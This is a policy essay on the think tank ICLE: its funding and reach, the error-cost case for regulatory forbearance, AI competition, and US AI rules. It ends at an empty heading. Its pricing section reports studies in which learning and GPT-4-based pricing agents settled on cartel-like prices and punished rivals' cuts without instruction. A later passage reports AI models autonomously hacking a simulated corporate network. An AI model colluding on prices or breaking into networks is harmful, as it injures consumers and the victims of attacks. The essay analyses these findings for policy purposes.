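# The International Center for Law & Economics and its critique of AI regulation

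## The organisation: people, publications, money and reach

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) is a nonprofit think tank in Portland, Oregon. Geoffrey Manne, a former law professor, founded it in 2009, and its scholars write on antitrust, telecommunications, privacy, intellectual property and artificial intelligence. They generally argue that governments should mostly apply existing laws, such as those on fraud or discrimination, to AI and write AI-specific rules only once harm is shown. ICLE takes money from technology companies that such rules would bind, so its critics question its funding as well as its ideas.

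### Law and economics

Law and economics studies legal rules by their effects on incentives, costs and welfare. After a road accident, a traditional lawyer asks who was at fault, while an economist of law asks how each possible rule would affect what drivers and pedestrians do next time. The economist prefers the rule under which people take the precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent. A precaution that costs B and removes a probability p of a loss L is worth taking when B is less than p times L. A regulation can be judged the same way, by comparing the harm it averts with its costs, including the useful products that nobody builds because of it. ICLE's main tool in antitrust, the error-cost framework, extends this comparison to the mistakes that courts and regulators make.

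This method does not inherently favour light regulation, since an analyst who thinks AI could cause very large losses will set L high and arrive at strict rules. ICLE stands apart in its view of the numbers, particularly its low confidence that regulators can know them accurately in advance.

ICLE dedicates its work to Henry Manne and Armen Alchian. Manne (1928–2015), Geoffrey's father, was dean of the George Mason University School of Law. In 1973 he founded what ICLE's *About Us* calls the first academic centre for law and economics. Alchian (1914–2013) was an economist who used property rights and the theory of the firm to explain how institutions shape behaviour. ICLE models its approach to economic questions on his, which was intuitive and non-technical.

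### From Microsoft to Portland

Before 2009, Geoffrey Manne worked in both academic and corporate roles. He was a research assistant to Judge Richard Posner, another of the field's founders, practised antitrust law at Latham & Watkins, and taught at Lewis & Clark Law School from 2003 to 2006. He then joined Microsoft's legal department to build an outreach programme for law-and-economics academics. He held that job from 2006 to 2009, according to a biography from the International Center for Law & Economics (2022) filed with the House of Representatives. A newer ICLE biography, *Geoffrey A. Manne*, also lists a post as director of global public policy at the consulting firm LECG. The Microsoft job was similar to ICLE's current work, since ICLE describes its primary activity as organising and networking scholars.

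ICLE files its tax returns as International Policy Network US (tax number 52-2363626). That organisation dates from 2002 and for years was a small operation under Julian Morris, who had co-founded a London think tank called the International Policy Network. Its 2016 return, reproduced in Siviq's *International Policy Network Us Inc*, lists no employees and $230,000 of revenue, and it spent most of its money on grants abroad. Manne replaced Morris as president on 24 December 2018, and nearly the whole board changed at the same time, according to *International Policy Network*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit returns. Morris became ICLE's executive director and held that post until January 2020.

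Growth figures that run across that date mislead. Intellispect, a site that compiles tax returns, gives average revenue growth of 42.8% a year over nine years, but the early years in that average appear to belong to Morris's network. The series that ProPublica holds from 2019 onward is the safer one:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25m | $1.92m | $0.68m |
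| 2020 | $5.83m | $1.98m | $4.53m |
| 2021 | $5.03m | $2.88m | $6.68m |
| 2022 | $4.92m | $3.85m | $7.50m |
| 2023 | $5.94m | $5.17m | $8.63m |
| 2024 | $7.37m | $6.07m | $10.19m |

ICLE's spending tripled in five years. Its reserve at the end of 2024 would cover about twenty months of spending at that year's rate, so it could lose a large donor without closing. This counts a little in favour of its independence. Nearly half of the 2024 spending went on pay, including $505,000 for Manne and $360,000 for the executive director, Ian Adams.

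ICLE had 12 employees in 2022, according to Give Freely's *International Policy Network Us Inc*, and 14 in 2023. These counts exclude several people who do its research. In 2023 ICLE paid Mikołaj Barczentewicz about $161,000, Justin (Gus) Hurwitz $160,000 and Lazar Radic $128,000 as outside contractors for "content research", according to Intellispect's copy of the filing.

### Who writes on AI

ICLE's work on AI is split between two programmes. The innovation policy programme, directed by Kristian Stout, handles most questions about rules for developers and users of AI. Its senior scholars include Ben Sperry, the centre's lead counsel, who works on speech and on the liability of platforms for what their algorithms promote; Barczentewicz, who covers privacy and European technology law and also teaches law at the University of Surrey in England; and Jeffrey Westling. The competition policy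 programme, led by the Belgian-trained competition lawyer Dirk Auer, studies whether a few firms will dominate AI. Its senior scholars include Radic and Mario Zúñiga. Two economists, Brian Albrecht and Eric Fruits, work in both programmes. Adams has written on automation and the future of work, and Hurwitz runs the centre's programmes for academics.

ICLE also lists more than eighty academic affiliates, several of whom specialise in AI. According to ICLE's biographies, Jane Bambauer of the University of Florida studies predictive algorithms and chairs the law-enforcement subcommittee of the federal National AI Advisory Committee. Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama co-founded the Center for Law & AI Risk. Being listed as an affiliate is poor evidence of a person's views on AI regulation, though. The list still includes Larry Ribstein, a law professor who died in 2011, as well as Steve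 Salop and Hal Singer, two economists who generally favour tougher antitrust enforcement than ICLE does.

ICLE's staff publish their quicker commentary on Truth on the Market, the blog that Manne co-founded. Its *Authors* page lists nearly all of ICLE's scholars as regular writers. Guest writers include Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, and Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, whose groups are both sceptical of new technology rules. They also include Harold Feld of the consumer group Public Knowledge and the antitrust scholars Herbert Hovenkamp and Mark Lemley. Each post gives its writer's own view, which may differ from ICLE's.

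### How a position travels

ICLE typically presents an argument in several forms for different audiences. Its scholars file comments when an agency asks for them, as they did with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on a new broadcast television standard. They submit amicus briefs, in which an outsider to a lawsuit advises the court. The trade publication Law360 quoted one such brief in a case about whether Google is a common carrier, a business that must serve all comers. They also react to decisions within hours. ICLE published the statement *ICLE Scholars Note Amazon’s Challenged Offer-Selection Filters Can Benefit Consumers* (2025) the same day Germany's cartel office published its case against Amazon's method of choosing which sellers to feature.

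The material then reaches the press and other people's testimony. A site index of the International Center for Law & Economics includes a notice that The New Yorker quoted Albrecht on the economics of AI abundance. Other headlines from the center report Sperry's comments to Fast Company on algorithms and platform liability, and testimony on a Wisconsin app-store bill in which R Street, another think tank, cited Sperry's work. To a legislator, such a citation can look like a second, independent opinion even though it relies on the same analysis.

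ICLE also works through universities, its slowest channel. It has a fellows programme, a speaker series and a thesis competition, and it makes small research grants to law schools. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thanks participants in an October 2025 ICLE fellows' meeting for their comments on *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation. Dickinson argues that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have set off the same sequence of wonder, fear and legislation, and that the resulting statutes tend to age badly. In Dickinson's view, general law on torts, contracts, fraud and crime can handle AI because it does not depend on what the technology is. Dickinson also distrusts early rules because lawmakers lack the detailed, fast-changing knowledge that good rules would need, and because large incumbents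 have the most influence over what the rules say.

That argument is close to ICLE's own, but the acknowledgement is weak evidence that ICLE produced it. The article grew out of remarks that Dickinson prepared for a conference in January 2025, nine months before the fellows' meeting, and he also thanks other scholars and another conference. ICLE's part was to give a sympathetic scholar an audience and some comments on a draft. Similar support for many scholars over many years could well affect which ideas reach the law reviews, though the effect would be hard to measure.

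### Who pays

ICLE describes itself as independent and privately funded. It says it accepts no government grants and does no "contract" research, and it names its supporters only by type, as affiliated institutions, "industry partners" and individuals. Its tax returns are consistent with this. The 2023 return reports no government grants, and in 2024 donations made up 96% of revenue, with no income from selling services. But the distinction between a contract and a donation is a legal one, and a company that likes what a think tank already writes can support it with donations instead of commissioning research.

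American charities do not have to name their donors, and ICLE does not, according to InfluenceWatch, an online encyclopedia of advocacy groups. InfluenceWatch is run by the Capital Research Center, a conservative organisation in Washington that is not a political opponent of ICLE. It identified three donors from their own tax returns. The Charles Koch Institute, part of the libertarian industrialist's network, gave $592,000 in 2021. In 2022, the Sarah Scaife Foundation, a conservative funder, gave $125,000, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, gave $100,000.

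The Koch gift was about 12% of the donations ICLE received in 2021, and the other two gifts together were under 5% of those it received in 2022. Most of the donated money in those years therefore came from donors who are not publicly identified. These figures don't show whether technology companies supply a tenth of ICLE's budget or most of it.

Company disclosures identify some funders but not the exact amounts they gave. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) lists ICLE among the groups that received at least $10,000 from its public policy office that year. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its U.S. policy team, including "International Policy Network (IPN)". This is almost certainly ICLE, since the London group of that name closed in 2011, but the match rests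 on the name alone. Both lists have hundreds of entries and include Public Knowledge and the Center for American Progress, which often want more regulation of these companies, so being listed is weak evidence that a group agrees with the company. Amazon says it may disagree with a group on some points but expects its support to "help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests".

The sharpest published criticism comes from the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that investigates large technology companies. Its report *Working the Refs* names Amazon, Facebook and Google as funders of ICLE, and notes that Manne sat on the advisory board of the Antitrust Education Project, which campaigned against Lina Khan, President Biden's choice to lead the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The group's earlier analysis, *From the Data*, found that 113 of the Google-funded academic studies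 in its dataset dealt with antitrust, more than with any other subject, and that their number peaked in 2012, while the FTC and European regulators were investigating Google. These studies include a paper by Manne and Joshua Wright subtitled "The Case Against the Case Against Google".

The timing is suggestive, but scholars also write about antitrust cases because the cases are in the news, and a count of funded papers alone cannot separate the two causes. The dataset also had faults. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update* removed one scholar's papers and addressed a complaint from Aaron Perzanowski, who said he had never received any money from Google. His papers were included because of money that the group traced to his co-author. Some of that money came from a legal settlement, and Perzanowski disputed that it counted as a Google contribution.

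Google answered the critics directly in *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*, writing that it requires grantees to disclose its funding and that many academics on the list had attacked its positions. ICLE's nearest equivalent is the general statement that its scholars and affiliates choose the issues they think most pressing. The statement doesn't explain how ICLE chooses the scholars, and a funder who wants influence can get it at that stage without asking anyone to change what they write.

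In the German case, ICLE's scholars defended the seller filters of Amazon, which funds ICLE, on the ground that they steer shoppers to competitive offers. The money may have shaped that view, or Amazon may give to ICLE because people there have always thought this way about antitrust. Either way, only evidence about prices and sales can settle whether the filters help shoppers. The funding is a good reason to check ICLE's data and look for considerations it has left out, but it is no reason to think that a given argument is false. Dickinson's point about incumbents also bears on ICLE's own position, because if large firms have the means and motive to bend new rules in their favour, they also have the means and motive to pay for arguments against new rules.

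### Allies and reach

ICLE belongs to a group of market-oriented organisations that exchange staff and share some donors. Adams was vice president of policy at TechFreedom and before that worked at R Street, which ICLE's editor-in-chief, R.J. Lehmann, co-founded. Sperry was a legal fellow at TechFreedom, whose founder, Berin Szóka, used to write for Truth on the Market. Albrecht held fellowships at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and two Mercatus researchers, Alden Abbott and Satya Marar, write regularly for the blog. The link to the Cato Institute is weaker; one of its fellows, Brent Skorup, is on the guest list. TechFreedom, R Street, Mercatus and Cato all appear on both the Google and the Amazon lists.

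ICLE also gave $128,000 in grants in 2024, mostly to universities but including $25,000 each to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation and the James Madison Institute in Florida, according to Grantable's *International Policy Network Us Inc*. Both are state-level think tanks, and much American AI legislation starts in the states. In 2023 ICLE gave $50,000 to the Global Antitrust Institute, a unit of George Mason's law school that offers free economics training to policymakers. Tad Lipsky, who sits on ICLE's board, directs the institute's competition advocacy. The institute lists ICLE as a donor alongside Amazon, Facebook, Google and the Charles Koch Foundation, and states that donors have no say over its teaching materials or its submissions to governments.

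A few people in ICLE's circle have worked in or advised government. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the FCC, appointed Jonathan Williams, an economist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and an ICLE academic affiliate, as the commission's chief economist. Dean Alderucci, another affiliate, is on leave from Carnegie Mellon University to advise the House science committee on AI. Manne served on two FCC advisory committees, and an earlier chairman, Ajit Pai, appointed him to one of them. Williams and Alderucci had academic careers outside ICLE, and neither was on its payroll in the returns for 2019 to 2024, so their appointments are better evidence of shared outlook and acquaintance than of ICLE's power to place people. The similarity between ICLE's AI proposals and White House policy may not reflect ICLE's influence either, since officials and think tanks that read the same economists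 can reach the same position separately.

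## The error-cost argument and its use in AI antitrust

Most of ICLE's writing on AI regulation rests on the error-cost argument, which predates the centre. Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who soon afterwards became a federal judge, made it in *The Limits of Antitrust*, published in the Texas Law Review in 1984. He argued that judges cannot reliably tell which business practices hurt competition, so they will sometimes ban harmless conduct (a false positive) and sometimes allow harmful conduct (a false negative). According to ICLE's summary, *‘The Limits of Antitrust’ by Frank Easterbrook*, the law should minimise the combined cost of both kinds of error and of running the system.

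### The rule and its premise

Suppose a practice does harm H with probability p and otherwise brings benefit B. Leaving aside the cost of running the legal system, a court should ban the practice only if its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, or pH > (1−p)B. This rule favors neither plaintiffs nor defendants. Easterbrook prefers leniency because he also assumes that markets correct the mistake of allowing a harmful practice faster than courts correct the mistake of banning a beneficial one.

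ICLE's *Geoff Manne on antitrust enforcement* quotes Manne's defense of that premise. He argues that a monopolist's high prices attract new firms, which compete the profits away. A mistaken ban doesn't correct itself this way, because later courts follow the precedent and firms stop trying the practice, so nobody finds out what the practice would have achieved. In the formula, H is therefore smaller than it looks because it is temporary, and the lost B is larger because it lasts.

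Manne and Joshua Wright extended the argument to new technology. *The Limits of Antitrust in the New Economy* (Manne and Wright 2009) restated Easterbrook's premises. A year later, their *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* added the historical claim that economists tend at first to explain the unfamiliar practices involved in innovation as monopoly, and that courts react with similar hostility. According to the paper, a more favorable explanation has almost always followed. If that is right, enforcers looking at a new industry will usually set p too high.

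In an invented example, the case for allowing a practice depends on how much harm it might do. Suppose the probability that the practice is harmful (p) is 0.3, its benefit if harmless (B) is 60, and a ban has a value of 0. The expected value of allowing the practice for one period is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × H, where H is the harm it does if harmful. This is +12 if H is 100 and −18 if H is 200. Allowing the practice is better than banning it only if H is below 140.

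Now add a second period, in which everyone knows whether the practice is harmful and the regulator acts on that knowledge. With H at 200, the expected values are:

| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in both periods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow first; harm stops when the ban comes | −18 | +42 | +24 |
| Allow first; harm persists despite the ban | −18 | −18 | −36 |
| Ban first, but learn the truth anyway | 0 | +42 | +42 |

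Allowing the practice looked like a mistake over one period, but it can be the better policy over two because it produces information. This no longer holds if more than 40% of the harm carries over into the second period. In the last row, laboratory tests or experience abroad would show whether the practice is harmful without general use, so the best policy is to ban it first and lift the ban later. Waiting to regulate therefore makes sense only if a later rule can stop the harm and the information can't be obtained without general use.

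### Strategic forbearance

ICLE applied this reasoning to AI in comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2025. It called its usual position "strategic forbearance" and stressed that agencies should gather evidence while they hold back AI-specific rules. ICLE based this on option value, the value of delaying a decision that is hard to reverse. A regulator who waits can still write a rule later and base it on failures that have happened.

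The comments also draw on what Hurwitz and Manne call "regulation as a discovery process", the idea that regulators should assume they may have asked the wrong question or collected the wrong information, and should build ways of finding out into their procedures. Hurwitz and Manne argue that Amazon Prime would have failed if customers had disliked it, whereas a bad rule remains law however badly it works. ICLE wants agencies to use waivers, pilot programmes and conditional approvals, so that companies can deploy AI while officials watch the results.

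The argument for waiting has some merit, but rules can be easier to undo than it implies. ICLE itself recommends that future AI rules expire on a set date and undergo periodic review. If Congress took that advice, waiting would have less option value, because a rule that expires after three years is a much smaller commitment than a Supreme Court precedent.

### The spaceflight precedent

ICLE's chief example of successful forbearance is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft until the industry had gained experience. Operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and obtain their consent. The FAA kept its power to protect the public on the ground and could still issue rules after a serious injury or near-disaster. ICLE credits the law with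 helping to produce reusable rockets and private space stations, and believes the FAA now has enough flight data to write good standards.

ICLE gives 2023 as the end of the ban, but that is one of several end dates Congress has set. The ban was originally to last eight years, until 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) lists extensions to 2015 and October 2023, then three stopgap extensions that ran to May 2024. Congress then extended the ban to January 2025, according to the report's 2024 version, and later to January 2028. The ban has had at least seven extensions and will have lasted 23 years if it ends on schedule.

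Some of the delay was reasonable, because there had been few flights to learn from. The Congressional Research Service counts 15 licensed or permitted human flights from 2004 to 2020, and 27 from January 2021 to June 2024. But by 2023 the FAA thought that both it and the industry were ready for a new framework. The RAND Corporation, in a review that Congress had ordered, advised letting the ban lapse. Operators on the FAA's advisory committee unanimously called the ban crucial, and Congress extended it. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) also reports that the FAA admitted its indicators of readiness had no "specific and measurable metrics", and without an agreed test of when enough is known, an industry can always ask for more time to learn.

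The general passenger-safety rules that the waiting was supposed to inform still do not exist. The FAA also did not use its exception after a crew member died in a Virgin Galactic test flight in 2014, although the accident investigators did not recommend new regulations.

Two further details weaken the analogy with AI. Federal law requires operators and passengers to waive claims against each other, so the people the ban leaves exposed have given up much of the protection ICLE cites when it writes that operators "remain liable for damages under common law tort". And orbital flights have the best safety record, but NASA was a major customer for them and required designs with an estimated risk of losing the crew below 1 in 270. The industry therefore grew partly because of a demanding government buyer, as well as the absence of rules.

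The precedent shows that an industry can grow under forbearance without a passenger dying, but it is poor evidence for the second half of ICLE's promise, that rules will follow once there is enough evidence.

### Do markets correct themselves?

Jonathan Baker, a law professor and former chief economist of the FTC, accepted in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis* (2015) that courts should weigh errors, but argued that antitrust conservatives weigh them wrongly. In his view, they overstate how often courts condemn good conduct and how long such mistakes last, and they understate how often market power survives because entry is slow or the dominant firm can block it. Hovenkamp writes in *Antitrust Error Costs* that Easterbrook used error-cost analysis "to rationalize an anti-enforcement bias".

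One answer to Baker is Manne and Wright's history of practices that economists first condemned and later understood. Another comes from Manne and Auer's *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024), which lists market leaders that lost ground to entrants. Google overtook Yahoo despite starting with far fewer users, Google and Apple beat Microsoft in smartphones, and TikTok grew despite competition from Instagram. These cases prove that entry can succeed, but they all come from markets where it did, so they do not show how often it fails.

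Google's later history counts against the premise that markets correct themselves quickly. The FTC closed an investigation of its search practices in 2013 without bringing a case over them. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Chatbots have since begun to compete with search, and the judge took that into account when choosing remedies in 2025. The market may yet correct the problem, but a correction that takes more than a decade allows a lot of harm in the meantime. Baker's argument is stronger here. The speed of self-correction has to be established market by market, and Easterbrook's presumption is too strong where a leader can pay to keep rivals away from customers.

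### Foundation models: data and computing power

Competition authorities feared that AI would repeat this history. In the usual theory, a service with more users collects more data, which improves the service and attracts still more users, until competitors cannot catch up. A firm might also use its data advantage to compete in a neighbouring market such as AI.

Manne and Auer pointed out that the firms with the most data had not won. In April 2023 ChatGPT had about 207 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Google's Bard, although Google had far more data than OpenAI. They argued that data has diminishing returns, so having enough matters more than having the most, and that engineering and careful data selection matter even more. They added that many useful datasets are public. They also objected in principle to calling data a barrier to entry, because if data makes a product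 better, this comes close to calling good products a barrier to entry.

Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center updated the argument on ICLE's blog. *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (Abbott, 2026) cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. On some benchmarks, the lead of closed models over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shrank from 8.04% to 1.70% in about a year. Abbott reasons that a decisive data advantage would have kept the gap steady or widened it.

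That is decent evidence against a data monopoly but weaker evidence about competition among developers of leading models. The 280-fold figure refers to the price of using models with an older level of ability, while training a leading model remains very expensive, as Abbott accepts. Abbott is legally correct that high cost alone is not an unlawful barrier, but an economist assessing whether new firms will constrain established ones still has to consider that cost.

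The authorities have a stronger case on computing power. In a 2024 paper, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said it was too early to tell how competition would develop, but it found access to both data and computing power vital and saw risks in the links between AI and existing markets. The FTC had told the Copyright Office in 2023 that incumbents controlled computing power as well as data, so showing that data is a weak barrier addresses only part of its concern.

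The market in 2026 lends support to Manne and Auer's warning that the strongest competition for OpenAI might come from the incumbents that regulators wanted to restrain. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Google's new model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. So neither OpenAI, the early leader, nor Google, the company with the most data, has come to dominate the market. But Anthropic and OpenAI reached the top with billions of dollars and much of their computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

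### Partnerships and tipping

The next dispute is whether such deals are a way around the barrier or part of it. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, sees them as a way around it, because start-ups bring ideas and talent, large firms bring capital, infrastructure and customers, and more companies can compete as a result. ICLE submitted comments to the official inquiries. Manne, Auer and Zuniga (2024) wrote *CMA Invitation to Comment on AI Partnerships* for Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) wrote *DOJ Invitation to Comment on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence* for the US Justice Department.

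The CMA took no action against any of the partnerships it examined. It decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and Microsoft's in OpenAI, did not qualify for a merger investigation. These decisions concerned its jurisdiction and did not settle whether the deals help or hurt competition. In January 2025, FTC staff reported on the contracts behind the same three partnerships. They found that the contracts gave the cloud companies shares of revenue and some rights of consultation or control, and required the AI developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder to switch suppliers and limit other start-ups' access to computing power.

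Both accounts can be true, since a deal can add a competitor in models while strengthening the leaders in cloud computing. Abbott's test, whether an arrangement substantially shuts out rivals without offsetting benefits, is a sensible way to separate good terms from bad. Someone has to read the contracts to apply it, which is a reason for inquiries like the FTC's.

Marar also opposes acting before a market "tips", meaning before one firm's lead starts to reinforce itself. This is a hard case for the error-cost argument because once a market has tipped, new entry no longer corrects a mistaken permission, and the outcome resembles the row of the table that totals −36. But a regulator who acts early must guess which markets will tip, and a guess based on ChatGPT's position in 2023 would probably have been wrong. So far, the record on AI models favours waiting, but a mistaken permission would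 take much longer to correct in cloud computing and chips, where entry takes years of construction.

### Algorithmic pricing

Pricing software tests ICLE's separate claim that existing law covers the harms. American law punishes competitors who agree to fix prices, but not those who each decide alone to keep prices high because they expect the others to do the same.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices and adjusted them based on the resulting profit, with no agreement, no instruction to collude and no way to communicate. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, and usually captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned. When the researchers forced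 one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, as cartels do to punish cheating, and both then raised their prices again.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which made the result easy to dismiss as a curiosity. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, made it harder to dismiss by giving the pricing job to agents built on GPT-4, which reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how high the prices went. Abada and Lambin (2023), however, in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, traced some of the high prices in such simulations to programs that had explored too few alternatives. If they are right, part of the apparent collusion is poor learning, which better software might fix.

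German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues could not observe which stations adopted the software, which is the study's main weakness. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. In the 2020 version of the study, margins rose by about 9% on average after adoption, but not at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted and rose by 28% when both did. If the software had only helped stations understand their customers, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors, so the pattern points to weaker competition.

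The best-known American case involves something closer to an old-fashioned cartel. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that the company collected private lease data from competing landlords and used it to recommend rents to them. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to limit its use of such data and admitted no wrongdoing. In a case over Las Vegas hotels, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that competitors do not break the law merely by licensing the same pricing software. New York and California passed laws on shared pricing algorithms that autumn.

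An error-cost analyst should treat these situations differently. Pooling rivals' private data has a high p, and Abbott's list of conduct that deserves scrutiny already includes collusive arrangements, so the RealPage suit fits the approach of applying existing law. A ban on all pricing software would do harm, because software also lets sellers cut prices quickly when demand falls. The hard case is programs that learn to keep prices high by themselves, as in the experiments. Because there is no agreement to prosecute, existing law allows this conduct, however much evidence of harm builds up. Forbearance is still defensible while the field evidence is this thin, but if the German result is repeated elsewhere, the remedy will have to be a new rule.

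### Harm that cannot be undone

The most serious objection to waiting is that the harm could be too large for any later rule to repair. In the example above, with B at 60, raising H to 6,000 means that a probability of just 1% justifies a ban. If the harm is also permanent, option value favours precaution, because the decision to allow is then the irreversible one.

Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023) wrote ICLE's comments to a US Commerce Department agency, *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*. They opposed basing new rules on the fear that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. They described existing systems as "essentially just advanced prediction engines", nowhere near general intelligence, though they conceded that this presumption might need revisiting as the technology progressed. They took crime and discrimination more seriously, and proposed punishing people who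 misuse AI instead of restricting those who build it.

They also argued that precaution can cause deaths. As an example, they cite a study that linked Japan's retreat from nuclear power after the Fukushima accident to lower energy use and more deaths. The point is fair, and it applies to AI that might speed up medicine. It shows that a ban can have serious downsides, which the formula already includes as B, but not that B exceeds a catastrophic H. Stout and colleagues offer no estimate of p or H for that case and treat the probability as too low to count.

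That judgment now looks wrong, at least for cyberattacks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The conditions favored the attacker, since the models' safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave some extra access. The result therefore does not show that a real company's network would be as easy to break into, but the capability can no longer fairly be called speculative. The word better fits the loss of human control over AI, where disagreement about p remains wide.

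Punishing the wrongdoer is also a weaker remedy here than for fraud. A court may be unable to reach an attacker abroad, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. The open models that Abbott counts as proof of healthy competition are therefore also the clearest case of a release that no regulator can reverse. Their benefits to competition still belong in B, but the "wait and see" argument does not apply to them in its usual form.

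In the British test, the institute learned what the models could do by having them attack a simulated network, without waiting for a criminal to attack a real one. Where such testing works, a short delay before release can give regulators much of the knowledge that ICLE expects from deployment, at lower risk. Tests will reveal less about how useful a model is or how people will adapt to it, so ICLE's preference for learning from experience remains the better policy for most everyday uses of AI.

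## American AI rules: existing law, federal policy and state bills

Since 2023, ICLE has urged the federal government in a series of filings to wait before adopting new AI rules. Its view of existing law has hardly changed, but its main concern has shifted from a federal AI agency to the state legislatures.

### From a federal licence to state laws

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that AI needed a central regulator. A month later Stout and colleagues advised the Commerce Department against one. They borrowed Easterbrook's 1996 remark that a "law of cyberspace" would be no more useful than a "law of the horse". They pointed out that when burglars use cameras, the law punishes the burglary rather than licensing cameras. They also warned that a rule costing every firm $1 million a year would hurt small firms most, and could even benefit OpenAI if it raised rivals'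 costs by more than OpenAI's. Instead of licensing, they suggested that the government look into strict liability or product liability for AI, which would make developers pay when their products cause harm.

In *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics, Request for Information*, Stout (2023) asked the White House in July 2023 for rules that were "harm-based, rather than risk-based", though he called the Biden administration's early steps on AI "commendable". On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, Stout criticized the order in a post titled "Biden's AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner". ICLE later cited the post to support its complaint that American proposals treat many different technologies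 as one thing.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. In its March 2025 comments, ICLE asked the federal government to override contradictory state rules and set minimum transparency standards for each category of AI application. It accepted that a proportionate "risk-based framework" might work. Two months later, a House committee proposed a moratorium on state AI rules with no federal rules to replace them. In ICLE's *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*, Stout called this "a fundamentally sound approach". The Senate rejected the moratorium in July.

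Fruits, Sperry and Stout kept the transparency standards only as a quotation in a footnote to their October 2025 comments on strategic forbearance. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, had become one of their two main requests. In an ICLE press release (2025), Stout called inconsistent state rules "the greatest immediate threat" to learning from experience. By then states had passed AI laws and Congress had not, so it made sense to shift the focus to state law. Dropping the federal standards is harder to explain, and it weakened the proposal.

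### Does existing law cover the harms?

ICLE cites a handful of cases to support its claim that existing law suffices. The FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had sold its chatbot as the "world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work. In September 2024 the commission began Operation AI Comply, a campaign of warning letters and complaints against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. A year earlier, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup, which it accused of programming its recruiting software to reject older applicants.

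These cases show that using AI is no defence, but they were easy because a false advertisement or an age limit written into software can be identified without examining a model. It is harder to apply the law to a program that learns from past hiring decisions to favour some applicants, without anyone having programmed it to. The doctrine of disparate impact can cover such programs, since it applies to practices that fall much harder on one group without good reason. ICLE cites the Justice Department's support in 2023 for tenants who argued that SafeRent's screening software disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters. But a rejected applicant has to suspect the software before suing, and outside a few fields such as credit, general law rarely requires anyone to disclose its role.

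The record on enforcement is mixed. ICLE cites an October 2025 law firm article reporting that Operation AI Comply had continued under the Trump administration. That December, however, the FTC set aside one of the campaign's orders, against the AI writing service Rytr. The federal retreat is clearer on discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the EEOC took down its 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms, which ICLE cites from an archived copy. Private plaintiffs and states can still sue, but ICLE's assurance is weaker when federal agencies have stopped enforcing the part of discrimination law that a learning system is most likely to violate.

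ICLE also objects to one use of existing law. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that this applies even when they use complex algorithms. ICLE recommends applying technology-neutral rules to AI, yet it lists this one among the barriers to AI. It argues that giving reasons does little to achieve what it takes to be the rule's real aim, equal treatment of equally qualified borrowers. But reasons also help borrowers find mistakes in their credit files, which a test of average outcomes would not do.

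### Rules that assume a human operator

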